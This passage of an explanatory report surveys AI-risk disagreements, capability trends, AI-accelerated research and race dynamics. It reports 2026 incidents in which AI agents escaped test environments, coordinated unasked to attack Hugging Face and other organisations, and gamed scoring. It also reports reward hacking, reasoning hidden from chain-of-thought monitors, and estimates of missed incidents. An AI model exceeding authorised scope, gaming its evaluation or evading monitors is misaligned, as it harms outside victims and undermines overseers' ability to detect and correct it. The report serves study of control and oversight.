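The study also covers only the reasons people give, which may not be why they hold their views. A guest whose view comes from a dislike of technology companies, or from having a career that depends on AI, might justify it to Fridman with a forecast. Guests may also leave out values they take for granted. The models inferred many unstated values, but they could infer only those that a guest's argument seemed to need.

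### When opponents try to persuade each other

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used a different method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. The 11 participants who were worried about AI were experts in relevant fields. Most of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events.

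The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% during the project. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussion, the gap was still about 20 percentage points.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning disagreements that would change a side's conclusion if they were settled. One of the best that could be settled by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

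Answering one question may do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 35% if the evaluators find these abilities and 5% if they don't, and thinks both results are equally likely, for an overall estimate of 20%. A sceptic puts the chance at 1% if the evaluators find the abilities and 0.05% if they don't, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they will, for an overall estimate of about 0.1%. If the evaluators find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, but the gap between the two people widens from about 20 percentage points to 34. If they don't, the gap shrinks to about 5 points, but the worried person still thinks the danger is 100 times greater than the sceptic does.

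The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, for example by causing extinction or a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon and how quickly things might go wrong.

Koçak and colleagues see the project as support for their finding, since it also traced the disagreement more to forecasts and causal beliefs than to morals. The support is fairly strong, because the project used different people and a different method, and gave participants plenty of time to reveal unstated values. But it also shows that a disagreement about the future can be very hard to settle by argument, even among people who want to settle it.

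### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over the next five years, first if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks and then if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

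The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks that the experts considered most severe overall, and for misalignment, which was not among the five.

| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
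| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so the experts seem to consider misuse slightly more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from about 15% to 28%, and the experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so the two estimates came partly from different people. The dangerous capabilities category also covers harm from malicious people and accidents as well as from misaligned systems. So the ranking can't show whether people or AI systems are the greater danger.

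The experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower average severity, probably because they disagreed so much about it. Some considered it implausible with current systems, while others thought it was unlikely but could be very fast and catastrophic if it happened.

"Catastrophic" here also includes harms far less severe than extinction. More than a million deaths would count, and so would $100 billion of damage, which is less than Hurricane Katrina caused. The panel may have been unusually worried, since some members nominated themselves and all specialised in AI risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be less well calibrated than good forecasters.

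Estimates of extinction are usually lower. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 5%. A different group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A disaster from one cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the wording must have affected the answers. These are rough guesses, made before companies began selling capable AI agents.

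### What a 10% estimate means

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no additional measures are taken. This is alarming, but it doesn't mean the experts think catastrophe is inevitable, since someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster thinks there is a 90% chance of avoiding it. The researchers use 10% only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that small changes in their definitions could move a risk above or below it.

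The experts' answers also imply that people can reduce the danger. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by almost half when they imagined pragmatic measures being taken. Anyone who thought loss of control was inevitable would have given the same figure in both cases.

An average can also hide the people who think disaster is inevitable, so a survey needs to report more than an average to show how many of them there are. If one person in ten is certain of catastrophe and the other nine are certain it won't happen, the average is 10%. It is also 10% if all ten think the chance is 10%.

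None of this makes a 10% risk acceptable. Few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, even though the crash wouldn't be inevitable. According to Saeri and colleagues, many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

### How framing affects the remedy

People also disagree about remedies because they have different pictures of what AI is for. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) calls these pictures sociotechnical imaginaries, meaning shared visions of the future that influence what institutions do. It compares three texts, each representing a larger group.

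MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI threatens human survival and calls for an international halt or very strict limits. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) presents technology as the source of growth and abundance, so it treats stagnation and regulation as enemies. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, starts from how technology harms marginalised communities. It wants those communities to have more power over technology, including the ability to refuse harmful systems.

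How people frame AI can lead them to rule out a remedy before they look at the evidence. Andreessen's manifesto says that more technology can solve any material problem. If that is true, having less of a technology is never the only solution, and there is little point in asking whether AI is an exception. Similarly, someone who sees AI only as a threat to survival may pay too little attention to the people who would lose a useful medical tool in a general halt.

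Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups treat the future as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies that people consider. This is less convincing, because MIRI wants governments to change course, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that the Distributed AI Research Institute does not regard AI as inevitable. One text also can't represent a whole group very well. And the policies a group proposes may follow from its beliefs about the world as well as from its framing. If MIRI is right about where present methods lead, a halt is a reasonable response.

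*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2025), by Amadori and colleagues, classifies people by what they expect to happen:

- On the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower every rival.
- On the extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and die out or be permanently disempowered.
- On the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human tasks without ending or fundamentally changing civilisation.

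The dominance and extinction doctrines both predict extraordinarily powerful AI, but they differ on whether the winner of a race could control it, and that difference is enough to reverse the policy. A government has a strong reason to race if it thinks the winner could control the AI, and to stop everyone from building it if it thinks nobody could. Someone who believes in replacement would see less need for a race or a ban and might concentrate on jobs and misuse.

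### The main cruxes

Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly because they answer seven questions differently. The first five affect P(lost if built), the chance of losing control of a superintelligence once one exists. The sixth affects both that chance and whether anyone builds one.

1. **Will AI improve gradually enough for people to correct it?** A sudden jump in capability would seriously weaken LeCun's case. Many years of steady progress, with safeguards that worked at each stage, would weaken Yampolskiy's.
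2. **Can developers give AI systems the aims they intend?** Optimists who rely on design need the answer to be yes. A reliable way of reading a system's aims from its internal workings would help to settle this.
3. **Will dangerous systems reveal themselves while they are still weak?** Researchers can test part of this by planting hidden aims in a model and seeing whether other researchers find them. If they nearly always did, pessimists would have less reason to fear that a system could hide its aims until it could win.
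4. **Could people recover from a serious failure?** This is the disagreement behind two of the three roots between LeCun and Yampolskiy. The answer may differ between kinds of attack, because people can restore a computer network from backups but can't recall a virus.
5. **Would greater intelligence be enough to overpower humanity?** If progress depends heavily on slow experiments and on access to factories and laboratories, even a hostile superintelligence might be containable for a long time.
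6. **Will companies and governments hold back when they see danger?** Someone who expects them to can accept most of the pessimists' technical arguments and still be fairly optimistic. Someone who expects competition to win may be pessimistic even if alignment turns out to be easy, because people could still misuse AI or gradually hand over control.
7. **How much risk is worth taking?** Suppose two people agree that building a superintelligence has a 2% chance of ending in extinction and a good chance of curing most diseases. One might want to go ahead for the sake of people who are ill now, and the other might refuse because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Better forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement.

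## Whether human control is keeping pace with AI capability

Several of these cruxes depend on whether people's ability to find and correct faults in AI systems is improving as quickly as the systems themselves. Researchers can track capability over several years with standard tests. Their evidence on control consists only of separate results that are hard to combine and a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into computers without permission. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that capability is rising quickly, but much less sure how far control is falling behind.

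### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR times people on a large set of tasks, gives AI models the same tasks, and estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. The model itself may finish the task much faster, so a task that takes a person an hour may take it minutes.

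On METR's original plot, the time horizon of the leading models, meaning the length of the tasks they can finish measured by how long a person would take, doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on the news site The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year.

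These figures are less exact than they look. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) points out that once models can do most of the tasks in a set, the results depend more on how researchers analyse them. In March METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and some horizons fell by 20%. But at the current rate of doubling, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% drop in little more than a month, so errors of this size hardly affect the trend. The longest tasks are a bigger problem, because METR has only estimated how long people would take to do them.

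Many jobs also need a success rate above 50%. If a project needs five week-long tasks in a row, and a model has an independent 50% chance at each, it will complete the whole project about 3% of the time. But if a computer can check each result, the model can try again, and three attempts at one task give it an 87.5% chance of at least one success. So a 50% horizon understates what a model can do when results are easy to check, and overstates it when they are hard to check.

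METR's update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers improve models largely by rewarding successful attempts, which works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

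Designing good tests is a large part of overseeing AI. If AI improves at writing code much faster than at designing safety tests, it will speed up the building of powerful systems more than the work of controlling them.

### Agents on real work

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), measures how well agents do work inside the company. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

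On these figures, the agents' 50% horizon was roughly two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like this to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. He is right that a score on tidy tasks is a poor guide to what agents can do in an office.

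But success rates at work can understate progress too, because people may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Suppose 80% of an agent's tasks are easy, and it succeeds at 90% of those and 10% of the hard ones, for an overall rate of 74%. A better agent succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but its users give it harder work, so only 40% of its tasks are easy. Its overall rate is 56%, although it is better at both kinds of task. OpenAI warns that its own figures may reflect such changes. Even so, those figures show success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubling in seven months.

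OpenAI's researchers are also relying much more on agents. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the average daily amount of agent work per researcher has risen from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. Staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One staff member thought he was better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

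### How much AI speeds up AI research

These agents are helping to build their successors. People call this recursive self-improvement, but the term has two meanings. OpenAI uses it for any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI, which is already happening. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, and nobody has built one.

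By Anthropic's own index, its model Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Four METR researchers made a more independent estimate, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

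*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to help from AI, but that the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the analysis. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. OpenAI, using its own version of an index that combines many benchmarks, found a much smaller acceleration in its own models. They have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while the research group Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024.

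| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR, from the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| METR's benchmark analysis, done in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
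| OpenAI's models against Epoch AI's trend | About 1.2 times |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the two periods overlap and the models differ. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of LessWrong posts, also shows how much the result depends on where one draws the lines. Dprkay suspects a single jump when Anthropic introduced its large Mythos models, followed by a more moderate acceleration, and finds that this fits METR's graph quite well.

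If Anthropic is improving at about twice its old pace and OpenAI isn't, Anthropic's models should soon pull clearly ahead, but they hadn't by September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. However, METR's estimate draws on models that Anthropic hasn't released, so Anthropic may have a lead that isn't public yet.

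Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The figure comes partly from informal polls, and METR finds such reports hard to interpret, but it could be true even if the company's overall pace has only doubled. If AI makes 55% of the work on a project 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole project goes about twice as fast.

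The difference between 1.4 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic meets it if a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and further acceleration is likely. In August, Anthropic reported a less than twofold speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

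On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot, compares successive versions of this filing. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so even a company looking for an acceleration can find out late.

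### Whether a speed-up would feed on itself

A doubled pace of research may not start a runaway process, because the remaining problems may get harder as better AI speeds up the work. Suppose research advances in steps of equal size and the first takes 12 months.

- If each step takes half as long as the one before, the steps take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and any number of them fit into two years.
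- If each step takes 90% as long as the one before, ten steps take about six and a half years, and any number of them fit into ten years.
- If each step takes 10% longer than the one before, because problems get harder faster than AI gets more helpful, ten steps take about 16 years.

AI helps in all of these cases. The first two lead to an explosion, though much later in the second, and in the third progress keeps slowing. We can't tell from a single doubling which case we are in. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. As thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, readers can't check this part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

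The findings alarmed many people who study these risks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Others who broadly agree with him expect such risks to be a few years away. *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, puts the chance that superintelligence able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and expresses concern that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

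Sceptics argue that recent progress has depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue, and that gains on tests are often hard to find in practical use. A doubling at one company, on tasks with clear answers, is weak evidence for a forecast of disaster within months. But even if Christiano's forecast is several years too early, developers would still have little time to find better methods of control.

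### Tests of whether models stay within bounds

OpenAI's best evidence that control is improving is a test it built after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target that people authorised. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI adds at release, compared with 0% for Astra.

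This is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. A model that passes 300 independent tests might still have a true failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million runs. The test also covers only one kind of situation, and a model that behaves well there may not behave well elsewhere.

Astra looks much safer than Sol on OpenAI's test, but much more dangerous in September results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. With OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for Sol was 6.3%.

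Both results may be right. The Institute counted completed attacks, and Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded. If a new model tries half as often as the old one but each attempt is four times as likely to succeed, it will complete twice as many attacks. A model can therefore behave better and still be more dangerous. To keep the danger from growing, a developer has to reduce bad attempts at least as fast as the model's skill increases.

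Alignment doesn't necessarily improve with each version either. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review in thezvi, describes this model as highly intelligent but often bad at working out what the user wanted. It also reports reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. These are a commentator's impressions, not measurements, but reward hacking is the kind of fault that OpenAI's agents had shown in July.

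### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitoring may be getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it, directly or with another model, for signs that something is wrong. This works only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI has itself reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how well the model does without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Astra is roughly estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes, but it scored too high for the test to give a precise figure. From earlier data, the same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

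Half an hour of human thought is easily enough to decide to hide something, so a clean written record is now weaker evidence that a model isn't hiding anything. A long attack on a computer network would need more planning than that and would leave other traces, such as the commands the agent ran. Developers will have to depend more on other sources of evidence.

### Automated safety work

Some safety work is speeding up. Anthropic aimed to automate the search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its system with outsiders' attacks on its filters for biological weapons.

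That is real progress, but the problem suits automation because it is fairly easy to check whether a jailbreak has worked. The filters also protect against people who misuse the model, and finding weaknesses in the filters does little to show whether an agent has aims of its own.

OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both machine learning and alignment, and Anthropic is also trying to automate alignment research. Such systems could help human control catch up with AI capability if people can tell good alignment research from work that only looks good. METR's staff rejected all the tests that models designed for them, so they could evidently judge that work. They might find this harder with a more capable system whose mistakes were less obvious.

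Safety still depends heavily on human effort. The time OpenAI's researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, growing especially quickly after the July attack. The increase reflects how seriously the company took the problem, but more work doesn't necessarily produce more control.

Anthropic also warns in its filing that, as Claude does more of the company's research, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". This would be passive loss of control within the company that is supposed to control the system. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. The information would remain available, but people would depend on AI to tell them which parts to read.

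### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can check some of this, but only on the companies' terms. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but refused a few of its data requests and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

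The second reason is a good one if acceleration is dangerous, but it also means that the public has to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about AI. METR takes no money from AI companies, but Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between its staff and the companies' employees. This shows that outside oversight still depends on goodwill, but not that the assessment is biased. Its conclusions were hardly flattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for slower development.

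### What people and systems did in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to focus more on how the scoring worked than on stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A day earlier, according to an OpenAI report that dprkay links to, agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

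Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that people had misconfigured. The earliest of these tests was in April. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

It helps to separate what people decided from what the systems did without being asked. The UK Institute's experiment harmed nobody, but it belongs in the comparison because people deliberately made it possible for the model to misbehave.

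| Case | What people decided | What the systems did unasked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Set a hacking test in which some tasks were practically impossible, and left a way out of the test environment | Communicated, divided up the work and attacked a company outside the test |
| Anthropic's tests | Asked models to hack, using tests with the wrong settings | Broke into real organisations |
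| UK AI Security Institute | Switched off the safeguards and ran the model in a simulation | Attacked simulated targets outside its task |

The systems' contribution is clearest in the Hugging Face case, where nobody had told the agents to cooperate or to find out how the test was scored. It is less clear in Anthropic's case, because somebody had asked the models to break into computers, and a model may not be able to tell that a target is real if the test is badly set up. In the Institute's simulation, the model went beyond its task in more than a quarter of runs even though nobody had made a mistake with the settings.

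People also made decisions after the systems had acted. OpenAI chose how closely to watch its agents, and both companies chose when to tell the public. The companies have since paused some of their work, and officials have opened investigations.

### Repairable error or early failure

On one reading, these were human errors that people can repair. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the general argument for this reading in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing to hold it back, so AI development is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. All the known incidents involved a gap that a more careful team could have closed, and OpenAI's test suggests that training can greatly reduce a model's tendency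 to exceed instructions.

On the other reading, the incidents are an early failure of control. The agents did things that their developers didn't request or predict, and the developers took days or months to find out. People will always make some mistakes in setting up tests, so a system is safe only if it doesn't exploit those mistakes.

The two readings lead to different predictions about the next generation of systems. If the problem is repairable error, escapes per day of agent work should fall, even as agents become more capable. Investigators should be able to trace the remaining escapes to known precautions that somebody skipped, and models that pass one test of staying within bounds should usually pass others. If control is starting to fail, agents should increasingly find gaps that their developers didn't know about. Models that passed the developer's tests should misbehave in other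 settings and leave less evidence when they do.

A count of incidents alone can't show whether human control is keeping pace with AI capability. Suppose that better safeguards cut the number of escapes per day of agent work by 80%, while companies increase their use of agents elevenfold, as OpenAI's researchers have. The total number of escapes would more than double even though the safeguards worked well. Companies would need to publish both the number of escapes and the amount of work their agents do before anyone could tell whether control was improving.

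The known causes of the 2026 incidents were mostly ordinary mistakes, which fits the first reading better. The evidence about newer models is less comforting. Astra got opposite results on two tests of the same general tendency, which is expected under the second reading, though differences between the tests might explain the results. Current methods could probably have prevented the known incidents, but it is much less certain that those methods would contain systems that are far better at hacking and need to write down less of their reasoning.

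### Incidents that nobody found

People detected every incident described here, because an undetected incident can't appear on a list of incidents. The list therefore doesn't show what share of incidents people catch. For example, if people have found three incidents, there were probably three or four in total if they detect 90% of them, but about 30 if they detect 10%.

The delays suggest that detection wasn't very good. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches more than three months after the earliest test. These events were conspicuous and had victims outside the company, whereas misbehaviour that stays inside a developer's own systems has no outside victim to report it.

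Developers can estimate how many incidents they miss by testing their monitors. For example, in a study published in March 2026, METR tried to defeat Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents. Suppose a company plants 100 harmful actions among its agents' records and its monitors catch 80. If the monitors have also found 20 real incidents, the best guess is that there were 25, five of which went unnoticed. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to spot as planted ones. An agent trying to hide would be harder to catch than a planted action, so the true number would probably be higher. The estimate would get worse as agents got better at hiding.

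## Whether the development of superhuman AI can be slowed or stopped

If AI is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control it, they could gain time by developing superhuman AI more slowly, or avoid the danger by not developing it. Either would lower P(built), the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, at least over a given period. Many people think that neither is possible, because rivals would overtake any company or country that held back. In 2026 several AI companies held back, usually for a few weeks, and governments began to discuss the problem.

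### Why stopping might be impossible

People who think the development of superhuman AI cannot be stopped usually point to rivalry, profit and the spread of knowledge. In The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a corporate adviser observes that cooperation requires nations to trust one another just when each has the strongest reason not to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, report a more concrete version of this argument from the American Enterprise Institute. The think tank warned that a halt by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage, and pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

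According to *Keep The Future Human*, companies also hope to capture a significant share of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion by replacing human workers. Even 1% would be $1 trillion a year.

The spread of knowledge also makes AI development harder to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When there are many developers, the least cautious one may decide what happens, a problem researchers call the unilateralist's curse. If each of 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

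These reasons aren't equally good. Most of the 72 projects probably couldn't build a superintelligence, because the most capable systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. If only three developers were able to go ahead, the chance in the same example would be 14%. Companies also can't profit from a system that kills their customers. Rivalry is harder to answer, because a developer may believe in the danger and still prefer to take the risk itself rather than leave it to a rival.

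### How a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by being less careful. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

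Suppose there are two developers, A and B, e and μ are both 1, and neither developer knows how capable it or its rival is.

1. Both start by taking every precaution, so s is 1. Each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each can expect 0.5.
2. A lowers its safety level to 0.8. It now wins 68% of the time and can expect 0.68 × 0.8 = 0.54. B wins only 32% of the time and can expect 0.32.
3. B cuts its own precautions in response. They keep undercutting each other until neither would gain from another cut, which happens when both are at 0.5.
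4. Each again wins half the time, but now half of the winning systems cause a disaster. Each can expect 0.25, which is half of what it had at the start.

A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

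s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give further formulas for teams that know their own capability or everybody's. Applied to some simple cases, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
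| The same with half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same with capability counting for more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer. More surprisingly, the race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's positions. Suppose enmity (e) is 1 and everyone knows that team A is 0.3 ahead of team B. A will choose a safety level of 0.3, because B could then catch up only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain. If A is only 0.05 ahead, it will choose 0.05. Teams that know they are almost level therefore take hardly any precautions.

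The model explains well why careful people might take risks that they all regret. But it assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so P(built) is 1 and the model is only about P(lost if built). It also assumes that the teams choose only once and can't watch one another, make agreements or drop out.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested similar pressures on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. They found that falling behind drove participants towards the unsafe choice. Only the participant who chose unsafe development bore that risk, whereas losing control of a superintelligence would also ruin the rival.

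### Whether each side would stop if the other did

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs on this view and then revise them. They think that a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit and that winning is worth less because the loser could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each state would stop if it were sure the other would. The table shows what one state gets in each game. The numbers in the last column are illustrative, and in all three games only the order of the payoffs matters.

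| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in their revised game, but it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A state with even a slight doubt about its rival should therefore race, so the revision alone does not support restraint. In the trust dilemma, let p be the probability that the rival stops. Stopping is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so stopping is better if p is more than one half. Treaties, inspections and visible restraint can raise p. In a true prisoner's dilemma, these measures would not change a player's best choice unless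 they also changed the payoffs, for instance through penalties.

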